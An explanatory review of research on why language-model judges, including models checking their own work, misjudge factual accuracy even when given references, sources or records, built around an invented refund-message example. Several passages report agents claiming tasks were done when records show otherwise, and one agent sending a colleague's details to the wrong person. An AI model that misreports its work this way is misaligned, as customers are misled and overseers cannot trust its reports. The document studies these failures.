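# Why language models misjudge the factual accuracy of their own work even when given the correct facts

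## What self-checking is and what it means to supply the truth

Self-checking means asking a language model whether its own output is correct before anyone relies on it. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in conversation. Developers increasingly run these models as agents, which receive a goal and work over many turns, calling tools such as a search engine or a payment system and reading the results, before reporting back. A pipeline runs several model steps in a planned order. One common design, which Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) calls an evaluator-optimizer loop, alternates between a step that writes and a step that evaluates until the output meets a quality threshold or the loop runs out of rounds.

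A language model that evaluates outputs is a model judge. In *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write the operation as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, each C is a candidate output, and R is a score, a ranking or a selection. In self-checking, n is usually 1, and the judge decides whether that one output is right. The verdict then controls a gate, the point in a pipeline where an output moves on, returns for repair or goes to a person.

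The running example is an invented case in which a customer of an online shop has returned a lamp and wants the £40 back. The agent looks up the order, calls the refund tool and writes, "Your refund has gone through." The order record shows the refund as "pending". The pipeline gives the model this record and prompts it to judge whether the message is accurate. The correct answer is no, because a pending refund can still fail. A customer who thinks the money has arrived will not follow up.

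Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the full log of a run, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. An agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. A false success occurs when an agent reports a task as done but the system's records show otherwise. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measures this failure in customer-service and personal-app tasks.

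### True of the world, or true to a text

"Accurate" can mean factual, which is true of the world, or faithful, which is in agreement with a given text. A statement can be one without the other when the text is incomplete or out of date. If the bank paid the customer an hour ago but the shop's database does not show it yet, saying the payment has "gone through" is factual but unfaithful to the database.

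The distinction comes from research on summarisation. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators mark the unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. One system correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never gave the year. More than 70% of the summaries contained unsupported material, and over 90% of what the systems added from outside the article was wrong.

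A judge can apply either standard, and the prompt may not make clear which. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected answers to 300 questions from each of three small models and had a person label all 900. Seven model judges then compared the answers with short reference answers under different instructions. One instruction counted any claim the reference did not support as an error, while another counted only contradictions and specific false claims. Of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the human annotator had passed, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 under the first instruction and 40 under the second. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 28 and 24, so two capable judges had read the same ambiguous instruction differently.

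Judging is any model's verdict on whether an output is correct, and self-judging is a model's verdict on its own output. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) compares three forms of self-judging, in which a model rates its work in the same response, in a later turn that explicitly labels the work as its own, or as an unlabelled proposal. A pipeline can approximate the unlabelled condition with a fresh context, a new conversation in which the judge does not see that it produced the work.

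### Four kinds of supplied truth

Supplied truth is correct information that the judge receives along with the output. Without it the judge has only its stored belief, which is what the model would answer from training alone, and no training data contains the status of a particular customer's refund. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) showed three judges the same outputs with and without the source material. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left alone. Guessing scores 0.5. On one public collection, the judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The weakest judge with the source beat the best judge without it, even though the judges' prices differed 10- to 17-fold.

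A score of 0.78 still leaves many errors. Even after the judge is given the correct facts, it has work to do, and how much depends on the form in which they are given.

A **reference answer** is an answer in the prompt that the judge is instructed to treat as correct. The judge must still decide whether two wordings mean the same thing and whether an extra or missing detail matters. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on legal questions, the judge sometimes failed an answer that agreed with the official one but was less specific. Using a reference answer also presupposes that there is one right answer. Kumar and colleagues found that reference answers helped on such questions. On news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, a judge given a correct reference summary instead of the article scored 0.552, no better than the 0.565 of a judge given neither.

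A judge given a **source document** must still find the relevant passage and draw the inference. Kumar and colleagues describe a user who asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not answer the question. A judge that saw only this careful-sounding reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When given the passages, the same judge pointed to one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Searching was not the main obstacle in their tests, since the share of real errors that judges found fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points when the researchers placed the true source among ten irrelevant documents.

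A **task specification**, such as a refund policy or a list of formatting rules, states the requirements an output must meet. The judge has to work out whether the output meets each one. For some outputs, the specification is enough. A logical formula, for example, contains everything needed to check a proposed solution to it. Checking an action takes more information, since the shop's policy can show that the customer is owed £40 but not whether the shop has paid it.

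A **record of what happened**, such as a log, a tool result or a database row, comes closest to the facts but can leave the most to interpret. The judge has to know what "pending" implies, whether the row belongs to this order and whether it is current. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), agents reported 21 requests as fulfilled that were not, and in 20 of those cases the agent had checked the system's state at least once before reporting. The results of those checks included states that contradicted the report, notices that a job had been successfully submitted, totals for a whole directory, and changes that took effect only after the deadline. A policy of reading the target state at the moment of the report made one such error.

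### Measuring a verdict

In a one-step verdict, the model must use a single call to find the claim, find the evidence, compare the two and decide whether the claim is accurate. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) uses a simpler version, in which one prompt asks the model to answer a question in a few words and then mark its answer "certain" or "uncertain", without supplying the correct answer. In the refund example, the prompt would contain the message, the order record and a request for one word, "accurate" or "inaccurate".

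Suppose the shop's pipeline checks 100 refund messages, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, with these results:

| | Message is right | Message is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 86 | 6 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 4 |

The judge is correct on 90 of 100 outputs, the same score it would get by accepting everything. A false acceptance is a wrong output that the judge passes as correct, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that it passes, here 6 of 10, or 60%. A false rejection is a correct output that the judge fails, and its rate here is 4 of 90, or about 4%. For a gate meant to catch untrue refund messages, the false acceptance rate is what matters, and overall accuracy barely reflects it because wrong messages are rare.

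Real judges can instead lean toward rejecting correct answers. *Beyond Case Law* compares a model judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers and finds 88.3% agreement. Wrong answers that the judge accepted made up 0.9% of all answers, and wrong answers that it rejected made up 27.1%, so its false acceptance rate was about 3%. Its false rejection rate works out to 15%.

Some judges return a score, and the pipeline then applies a cut-off. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures such a judge without a cut-off. It is the chance that the judge scores a random right case above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If three right messages score 9, 8 and 4 and two wrong ones score 7 and 3, the right message scores higher in five of the six right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Accepting every message that scores above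 5 would still pass one of the two wrong messages and block one of the three right ones.

That toy value is near the top of what models achieve unaided. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviewed published results on how well a model's own confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones on factual questions. With no supplied truth, AUROC mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's simulation of a model with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers.

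### Why a self-check ought to work

Self-checking seems promising because checking an answer is easier than producing one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of sudoku, which takes much longer to solve than to check. Something similar holds for facts, as when a person recognises a name they couldn't recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight small open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. They found the same gap in GPT 5.4, a much larger model. When asked for the scores of basketball games from 2013, it was right half the time, but it accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones.

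Some models can also catch some of their own mistakes. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models graded the individual steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems. Their grades consistently matched those of human annotators on a larger share of steps than the models had got right. A model that approved every step would match the annotators only on the steps it had got right, so these models must have correctly rejected some of their wrong steps.

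Giving the model the correct facts should make the task even easier. The refund judge only has to compare one sentence with one word in a record, without recalling any facts.

The basketball result may not extend to self-checking, because the experimenters supplied the false scores, whereas a model checking its own work has to catch errors that were plausible enough for it to write. Davidson and colleagues note that "London" is harder to reject as the capital of France than "Banana". Skill at a task also does not reliably bring skill at checking it. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen models to solve mathematics problems and then had them judge another model's solutions. The smallest model's accuracy at judging stayed at 46%, the middle one's fell from 60% to 55%, and the largest one's rose from 64%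 to 69%. Training the same models to judge their own solutions instead raised their accuracy to 62%, 66% and 70%.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known negative result. It studied what the researchers called intrinsic self-correction, in which a model answers, reviews its answer and answers again with no outside information. On a sample of 200 grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. In another version, the researchers used the correct answers only to stop revision once GPT-4 was right. GPT-4 still wrote the revisions, and accuracy rose to 97.5%. Huang and colleagues concluded that models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning".

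That no longer holds as a general statement. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, repeated the exercise with five newer models and found gains on every benchmark when they pooled the models, though the gains varied widely in size. On satisfiability problems, which ask for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6% and never changed a correct answer to a wrong one. On the multiple-choice part of a reasoning benchmark, the same model corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, ending half a point lower. Stav and colleagues attribute the difference largely to how easily an answer can be checked. A satisfiability prompt contains the whole formula, so the model has the complete task specification from the start, even though the review stage adds no new information.

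Review can make work worse when the reviewer cannot see the instructions. When Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its work using feedback from a judge without the instructions, the share of instructions met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise, without giving it feedback, raised the share to 87%.

### The argument to test

The expectation that a judge will get the refund right, with the order record in the prompt, rests on an argument with five premises.

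1. The supplied facts bear on the claim. A record for a different order, or yesterday's copy of the right one, would not.
2. The judge uses those facts over its stored belief. It does not reason that refunds normally go through.
3. The judge compares substance and not wording. A fluent, confident confirmation earns no credit for its tone.
4. Authorship does not sway the judge. It would rule the same way on a stranger's message.
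5. The comparison settles the verdict. A judge that notes the "pending" status and then returns "accurate" has done the work and ignored it.

If all five hold, a check with supplied truth is reliable. Few experiments test them together, because most include only one or two of self-judging, supplied truth and a one-step verdict. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gives judges deliberately swapped reference answers, but the judges are not grading their own output. *Self-Attribution Bias* isolates the effect of authorship. The agents in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* report on their own work and can read the record, but over a whole run rather than in one call.

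Valjakka and colleagues report data that, unusually, combine all three ingredients, because two of their judges had also written some of the answers. Given a reference answer and the more lenient of two instructions, Llama-3-8B accepted 85 of about 134 of its own wrong answers (63%). It accepted 76% of Mistral-7B's wrong answers and 51% of Gemma-2-9B's. Gemma-2-9B accepted 33% of its own wrong answers, which also falls between its rates for the other two models. These figures don't suggest that either judge favoured its own work, but Valjakka and colleagues draw no conclusions from them, and both judges are small models from 2024. For current models, evidence on the full combination has to be assembled from experiments that each cover part of it.

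## When the supplied facts contradict what the model believes

A model may write "Your refund has gone through" because refunds usually do. If the same model then checks that message against a record marked "pending", it will catch the error only if it trusts the record over its own belief. Some researchers have studied this conflict by having models grade their own answers with documents or an answer key in the prompt. Others have given model judges a reference answer that contradicts what the judges believe, but had them grade answers they didn't write.

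### Self-judging with the facts in the prompt

In an early test, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) had five models answer questions from three public collections and then judge whether their own answers were correct, with and without retrieved documents (*Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*). On Natural Questions, one of the collections, GPT-4 without documents judged 90.2% of its answers correct, but only 34.6% matched the reference. With documents from a search system in the prompt, it judged 66.4% correct and 43.6% matched. Its judgments agreed with the scoring 51% of the time with the documents, up from 39% without them.

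Llama 2, by contrast, judged 58.4% of its answers correct without documents and only 5.2% with them, although a third of its answers with documents were right. Its judgments matched the scoring 73% of the time, but it would have matched nearly as often by rejecting every answer. The documents did not always contain the answer. The scoring also required an exact match, so it counted correct but wordier answers as wrong and made the models look more overconfident than they were.

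*Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (Tu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) studied longer texts with no facts supplied. The researchers broke each text into atomic claims, statements that each carry one piece of information, and had the model that wrote the text judge every claim. Their Self-Known score, K, is the share of supported claims that the model calls correct. Self-Unknown, U, is the share of unsupported claims that it calls incorrect, so 1 − U is the false acceptance rate. Even GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus averaged about 50% on Self-Known in a test that offered "none of the above" as an option. When the researchers added that option for ChatGPT, it stopped calling many supported claims correct, but its judgments of unsupported claims hardly changed.

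Tu and colleagues also derive a formula for the share of claims that are true, F = (1 − U) / (2 − U − K). They assume that a model approves exactly as many claims as are true, or F = K·F + (1 − U)(1 − F). The formula closely tracked human labels for ChatGPT's texts. The assumption did not hold for GPT-4 in the experiment by Ren and colleagues, where the model approved 90% of its answers when about 35% were right.

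The clearest recent numbers come from Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*. They wrote 755 questions about experimental solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a group of devices is, and computed the answer key from 45,441 device records. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, wrote 4,530 answers under six set-ups, ranging from no retrieval to database queries. About 20% of the answers were right. Qwen3-14B was also one of the three judges, so it was judging its own answers, although Han and colleagues do not present it that way.

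| Judge | Facts in the prompt | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (wrote the answers) | none | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| | retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% |
| | answer key | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | none | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| | retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| | answer key | 0.1% | 2.3% |

Even when given the answer key, Qwen3-14B accepted one in ten of its own wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted one in a thousand of the same answers, so comparing them with the key was not too hard. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model that had written none of the answers, accepted 17.0% of the wrong ones with the key, so the gap between Qwen3-14B and Claude does not have to come from Qwen3-14B having written the answers.

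When Qwen3-14B judged answers without any supplied facts, it accepted 67.9% of the wrong answers it had written without retrieval. It ranked the no-retrieval set-up as the best of the six, although that set-up was right only 4.2% of the time. A verdict adds little when both it and the answer come from stored beliefs. The smaller Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of the same wrong answers, so another model's beliefs were no more reliable.

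In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues describe a case much closer to the refund example, a support agent they built for a company's referral programme. In one version, GPT-5.5 drafted a reply, checked it against the records and rules it had retrieved, and then wrote the final answer. The check lowered the share of replies that made an unsupported claim, contradicted the evidence or broke a rule from 17.5% to 15.8%, but the share of cases in which the agent met the customer's need also fell, from 86.0% to 82.9%.

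GPT-5.5 also did the flagging, with a prompt the researchers had calibrated against human labels, so neither figure includes errors that GPT-5.5 misses in both roles. A shortage of facts does not seem to explain the small gain. In a separate test, putting the entire knowledge base into GPT-5.5's prompt lowered the rate only from 17.5% to 17.1%.

Models can repeat facts that contradict their own estimates. In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models how accurate they were in various academic subjects. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 93% of the questions correctly but underestimated its accuracy by 68 percentage points on average, while Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its own by 25 points. When the prompt included the true percentages, all 18 models reproduced them exactly.

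Three of the models also received a history of their answers, each correctly marked right or wrong. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked out their accuracy to within about one point on average, while Qwen2.5-7B was off by 16.5 points. A small model that can copy a surprising figure correctly may still fail to derive it from the evidence, and a self-check usually requires deriving it.

### Swapping the reference

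None of these experiments controlled whether the supplied facts agreed with the judge's stored belief. *Judging Against the Reference* controls this by changing the reference answer while keeping the question and the answers under review fixed. It uses about 1,000 questions from each of three public collections and 452 from a fourth. A random swap replaces the original reference with an answer of the same type from another question. For example, the reference answer for the best goalkeeper of the 2006 football World Cup changes from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II. A plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, in this case Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper.

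One of the questions is how many UC schools (University of California campuses) there are in the United States. The original reference is 10, and the randomly swapped one is 126. GPT-4o wrote one answer to fit each reference, and the judge received all four pairings of answer and reference.

| Reference in the prompt | Answer under review | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | There are 10 campuses | correct |
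| 10 | There are 126 schools | incorrect |
| 126 | There are 126 schools | correct |
| 126 | There are 10 campuses | incorrect |

The thirteen judges were therefore grading generated answers that they had not written themselves. GPT-4o is a partial exception because it both wrote and judged the answers, but their content had been fixed before it wrote them.

For N questions, a judge gives 2N verdicts under the original references and 2N under the swapped ones. Its accuracy A is the share of verdicts that agree with the reference in the prompt, and the researchers define the reference-polarity accuracy gap as

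RPAG = A(original) − A(swapped).

A judge that follows every reference it receives has a gap of zero, because it scores the same with the original and swapped references. If a judge instead ignored the references and graded by its own correct answers, it would score 100% with the original references and 0% with the swapped ones, a gap of 100 points.

Most judges scored above 90% with the original references. Random swaps lowered accuracy for every judge on every collection, though by very different amounts. The losses were largest on SciQ, a set of science questions. The table gives results for five of the judges on SciQ, and its last two columns show the two kinds of error under swapped references.

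| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepts the original answer | Rejects the answer that matches the swapped reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 76.9% | 52.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 8.8% | 81.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3% | 58.3% | 76.0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 8.2% | 1.2% |

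GPT-4o scored 49.8% because it rejected most answers, whether they matched the reference or contradicted it, and not because it was guessing. In effect, it required an answer to agree with both the reference and its stored belief, which no answer could do under a random swap. Qwen-2.5-72B came closer to ignoring the reference altogether. Qwen-3-4B-think, a version of Qwen-3-4B that reasons before it replies, accepted most answers that agreed with either the reference or its stored belief.

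When a model checks its own wrong answer, that answer often reflects its stored belief, and the reference contradicts it. A judge faces the same conflict when it sees the original answer with a swapped reference, so the false acceptances in the fourth column are the closest analogue to a failed self-check. On that measure, GPT-4o looks much safer than its overall accuracy implies, and Qwen-2.5-72B looks very unsafe.

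A real correction is usually more believable than a random swap, so plausible swaps make a fairer comparison. On SciQ, when the original answer contradicted a plausible swapped reference, GPT-5 accepted it 3.6% of the time, GPT-4o 6.3%, and Qwen-2.5-72B 59.2%. Some of Qwen's rate is ordinary leniency, because it also accepted 30.6% of the plausible wrong answers when the reference was the original. The remaining 29 points or so are a reasonable estimate of how much its stored belief added.

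GPT-5 was the strongest of the thirteen judges, losing at most 2.8 points on any collection under either kind of swap. Size alone did not make a model robust. Among the Qwen-2.5 models, the gap on SciQ under random swaps grew from 42.3 points at 7 billion parameters to 49.3 at 32 billion and 57.6 at 72 billion. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model lost 49.3 points in its ordinary version and 13.8 in its reasoning version.

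### Whether stored belief is the cause

*Judging Against the Reference* argues that the judges over-rely on stored belief. In its most direct test, a judge's own answer replaced the original reference on questions where the two disagreed. The gap nearly vanished on Natural Questions. The judges could therefore follow the grading instructions, and a swap did no harm when the judge already believed the new reference.

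On these questions it was the original reference that contradicted the judge's belief, yet accuracy with it was almost the same, so disagreeing with a correct reference did not by itself cause a collapse. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports a similar result. Its models answered questions and then judged answers with a reference in the prompt, and they judged accurately even on questions they had got wrong.

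The conflicts in this test may have been mild. In one example, the question asks for a word meaning the separation of church and state, the reference is "separationism", and GPT-4o's answer is "secularism". A judge can easily accept one word in place of the other, but accepting Joyce John II as a World Cup goalkeeper means disregarding a good deal of knowledge. The evidence fits a judge that tends to reject references that conflict strongly with its knowledge better than one that always prefers its own answer.

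The comparison of famous and obscure people supports this, because the gap was larger with the famous names for every judge. Where the answer was a person, the researchers replaced it with someone whose Wikipedia page attracts either many readers or few. Dwayne Johnson was the famous replacement on a question about who played the Elephant Man, and Jeong Ji-u was the obscure replacement on a question about who Ramkarpal Singh's father is. A judge has many associations with Dwayne Johnson that contradict the answer, but few with Jeong Ji-u.

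In one collection that labels its questions by how quickly the answer changes, the gap was small for fast-changing facts and larger for permanent ones. The refund check is therefore at less risk, because no model has a firm belief about the status of a particular order. The risk is higher when a model checks a chemical formula or a well-known date against a source that gives a surprising answer.

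Firm beliefs cannot explain every failure to use correct information. In the experiments of *Feedback Friction* (2025), a model attempted a problem, received targeted feedback from another model that had access to a near-complete correct answer, and tried again. The models resisted the feedback and did not fully correct their answers. The researchers ruled out overconfidence and familiarity with the data as causes. Although the experiments tested revision rather than judging, they give reason not to assume that stored belief is the cause whenever a model fails to act on what it has been told.

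### Instructions and step-by-step reasoning

An obvious remedy is to tell the judge to go by the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* tried several prompts with GPT-4o. The standard one, a widely used template from OpenAI, defines a correct answer by its agreement with the "gold target", explains the grades with examples and asks for a single-letter grade. The "direct" version adds that the target may differ from the judge's own knowledge and that the judge must not override it with outside knowledge. A third version includes worked examples with swapped references, in which Joyce John II is marked as correct. Two more have the judge write out its reasoning before the grade, one of them once and the other several times with a majority vote.

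| Prompt | SciQ, random swap | SciQ, plausible swap | PopQA, random swap | PopQA, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Direct instruction | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning with majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The figures are GPT-4o's accuracy gaps in percentage points, so lower is better. The direct instruction reduced the gap for every collection and both kinds of swap, but never eliminated it. The worked examples had little effect on SciQ, even though they demonstrate the behaviour the researchers wanted.

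Reasoning narrowed the gap for plausible swaps on all four collections, but its effect on random swaps was mixed. It widened the gap on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points, and slightly on Natural Questions and on FreshQA, the collection with the change labels. It narrowed the gap on PopQA, which consists largely of "who" questions. The researchers suggest this is because a swapped name still makes sense as an answer to a "who" question.

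To see how reasoning could do harm, they read 50 of GPT-4o's explanations from cases that it had judged correctly without reasoning and incorrectly with it. In all 50, reasoning had let the model recall its own knowledge and favor it over the reference, although the instructions told it to set that knowledge aside. In one, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and both the swapped reference and the answer under review named Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was wrong and that the answer repeated the mistake, named Shere Khan as the right answer, and marked the answer under review incorrect.

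The prompt experiments cover only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The reasoning versions of Qwen-3 had much smaller total gaps than their ordinary counterparts, as did GPT-5. Asking an older model to explain itself evidently doesn't work as well as training a model to reason. But the small Qwen-3-4B-think still accepted 76% of the original SciQ answers when the reference contradicted them, so a model with a smaller gap can still make a dangerous kind of error.

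### Is it sensible to override a false reference?

One could object that GPT-4o did nothing wrong. Bing Russell is not Mowgli's enemy, and a person who found that name in an answer key would suspect a mistake. On this view, the experiment penalises judges for being right, even though it is useful for a judge to notice a bad reference.

This argument has some merit, but the template gave the judge no suitable way to flag a doubtful reference. Its three grades were correct, incorrect and not attempted. A pipeline that receives "incorrect" will treat the answer as not matching the reference and may send a matching answer back for repair. With a grade for doubtful references, GPT-4o could have reported the conflict without misreporting the comparison. The instructions also define correctness by the reference, and the direct version explicitly forbids what GPT-4o did.

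The objection also assumes that the model's belief is true, which is often not the case when facts change. *Beyond Case Law* describes how a 2022 reform split South Korea's national fire-safety code into a performance code and a technical code. It reports that models trained on older text often state the obsolete standards, but it gives no rate. Search engines make this worse by ranking the old pages first, because those pages have had years to accumulate clicks. A judge that overrode a current regulation in favour of a remembered one would be making the same error as GPT-4o did with Mowgli, except that here the model's belief would be false.

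Judges also don't reliably catch plausible false references, which matter most because real mistakes in a reference look more like plausible swaps than random ones. Under plausible swaps on Natural Questions, Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98.4% of the answers that matched the false reference and GPT-5 accepted 99.6%. GPT-4o, which had rejected most of the matching answers under random swaps, accepted 71.2%. These verdicts are correct under the instructions, but they offer little protection from a faulty answer key. A judge that rejects only what sounds absurd will miss most real mistakes and still reject some surprising but true facts.

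In question-answering experiments, models make the opposite error and trust misleading context. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) built 959 multiple-choice questions for *MisleadQA*, such as what California's minimum wage was on 1 January 2015. For each question, they wrote one passage with the right answer and two misleading passages that supported the same wrong answer. One misleading passage was false, and the other was true but about a different year, place or entity. For example, it might give the minimum wage a year later. They tested six open models, each on questions it could already answer without help.

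The false passage alone moved the models from the correct answer to the wrong one in 75.4% of cases, and the true but inapplicable passage did so in 29.3%. When the prompt also included the correct passage, these rates fell to 21.0% and 0.9%. The false passage misled the models 38.1% of the time when it came before the correct one and 3.9% when it came after.

The true but inapplicable passage is like a genuine record for the wrong order, a common hazard in self-checking. Wang and colleagues asked the models whether such a passage applied to the question, and the models recognised in 62.4% of cases that it did not. Even when they recognised this, the passage sometimes still decided their answer, and they chose the wrong one 20.3% of the time when given only that passage.

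Telling the models to use only applicable context, and otherwise to abstain, roughly halved the errors from inapplicable passages, mostly because the models abstained more often. The instruction also lowered their accuracy even when the correct passage was present. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting correct, misled and abstaining responses together, since a lower error rate can come with fewer correct answers.

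A model's confidence is little use as a warning here. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) measures uncertainty from the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs. Correct context made the models more accurate and more certain, but misleading context could also make them certain of wrong answers. *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts* reports the same pattern and identifies a particular risk for agents, because an agent's earlier output may return as context for a later step. If an agent wrongly records "refund completed" in its notes, it could later treat that as a supplied fact when it checks its message.

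Remarks from other agents can affect a judge too. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six judges rate the same answers with and without seeing a discussion among other speakers. The discussion shifted different judges' ratings in opposite directions. Supplying the benchmark's correct answer was much more useful, raising the share of known-correct answers that judges rated highly from 73.3% to 97.5%.

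Either the model's stored belief or the supplied text can be wrong, and the experiments do not support a general rule of trusting one over the other. For a gate, it is safer to have the judge follow the reference and report any conflict separately, so that a person or another check can decide whether the reference needs correcting. This still depends on the quality of the reference.

### Incomplete and faulty references

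In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues found that the quality of the reference can matter more than the strength of the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a weak judge, agreed with human annotators more closely when it had good references than GPT-4o did with model-generated ones. They also found that judges struggle with questions they cannot answer themselves, and that good overall agreement with annotators can hide this. A model checking its own mistakes is mostly dealing with such questions. If it also writes the reference, it is likely to repeat the same mistakes there.

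Human references also have faults. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims from 2,760 replies that human operators had sent to customers. They could verify 74.8% of the claims against the company's knowledge base and records, and only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claims. Many of the remaining claims may well have been true, since about half concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete on the agent's side. For example, an operator who can see the payment system may correctly write that a refund has arrived, while a judge with only the shop's database finds no support for it.

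Rewarding an agent for repeating such claims teaches it to state things it cannot check. Stoianov and colleagues compared two versions of a training reward. The hallucination rate was 39.1% when agents got credit for covering everything in the operator's reply, and 32.5% when they got credit only for the claims the researchers had verified. However, the agents trained on verified claims met the customer's need a little less often, 68.3% of the time against 72.6%.

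A judge sometimes cannot reach a verdict even when every supplied document is accurate. In the solar-cell experiment by Han and colleagues, the judge received at most eight retrieved passages per question, while a median or a trend could depend on hundreds of papers. This largely explains why the passages barely helped Claude Opus 5.5. They did not help much with questions about a single paper either: the judge accepted 30.0% of wrong answers with passages and 35.0% without. A paper on solar cells typically reports several devices, and a judge that finds an efficiency of 16.5% in the text may be unable to tell whether it belongs to the best cell or to a comparison sample.

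When Claude Opus 5.5 judged answers based on database queries, it accepted 46.6% of the wrong ones if it saw only the question and the answer. It still accepted 26.0% when it also saw the query and up to 50 rows of results, but only 0.8% when it had the answer key. When it could see the query, it noticed that some answers used a mean where the question asked for a median, and that a loose filter had mixed lead-free tin cells with tin-lead alloys.

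Missing context is harder to detect than contradictory context, because nothing in the prompt looks wrong. *Beyond Case Law* tests this with 3,395 questions that each need two linked regulations. One question concerns "windowless floors", on which the openings must not exceed one-thirtieth of the floor area. The fire regulation states this limit, but a building regulation defines floor area. A model given both texts should choose the area enclosed by the centrelines of the walls, while a model given only the fire regulation should choose the option that the question cannot be answered. Models with extra training on the legal domain were more likely to give a specific answer anyway. Such training may give a model just enough stored belief to fill in the missing information.

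Models also have trouble discounting facts that are wrong only some of the time. When Yin and colleagues flipped 30% of the right-or-wrong labels in the histories they gave to models, GPT-5.5's average error in estimating its own accuracy rose from about 1 point to 28.5 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose from 0.5 points to 24. Qwen2.5-7B's error fell from 16.5 points to 11.4, so its own errors and those in the labels happened to offset each other.

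## When the judge goes by how a report sounds

A judge can trust the order record completely and still approve the message "Your refund has gone through" if it never properly compares the message with the record. The message is fluent and confident, as most true confirmations are. The third premise was that a judge gives no credit for fluency or confidence, and much of the evidence on this premise comes from agents that report work as finished when it isn't.

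### False success, honest failure and lying

A false success differs from an honest failure, in which the agent admits that the task is not done, for example by saying that the refund needs manual approval. A false success is a lie only if the agent also knows that its claim is false and intends the customer to believe it, and a log or database row can't show either.

*Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which studies agents that act in physical or simulated spaces, found false reports of success from agents that had made no progress. Their behaviour doesn't show whether they misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the episode. Other cases look more like confusion. In an example from *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an agent had to message two colleagues about their passwords. It failed to open the second conversation but carried on as if it had succeeded,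 and sent Mark's details to Mike.

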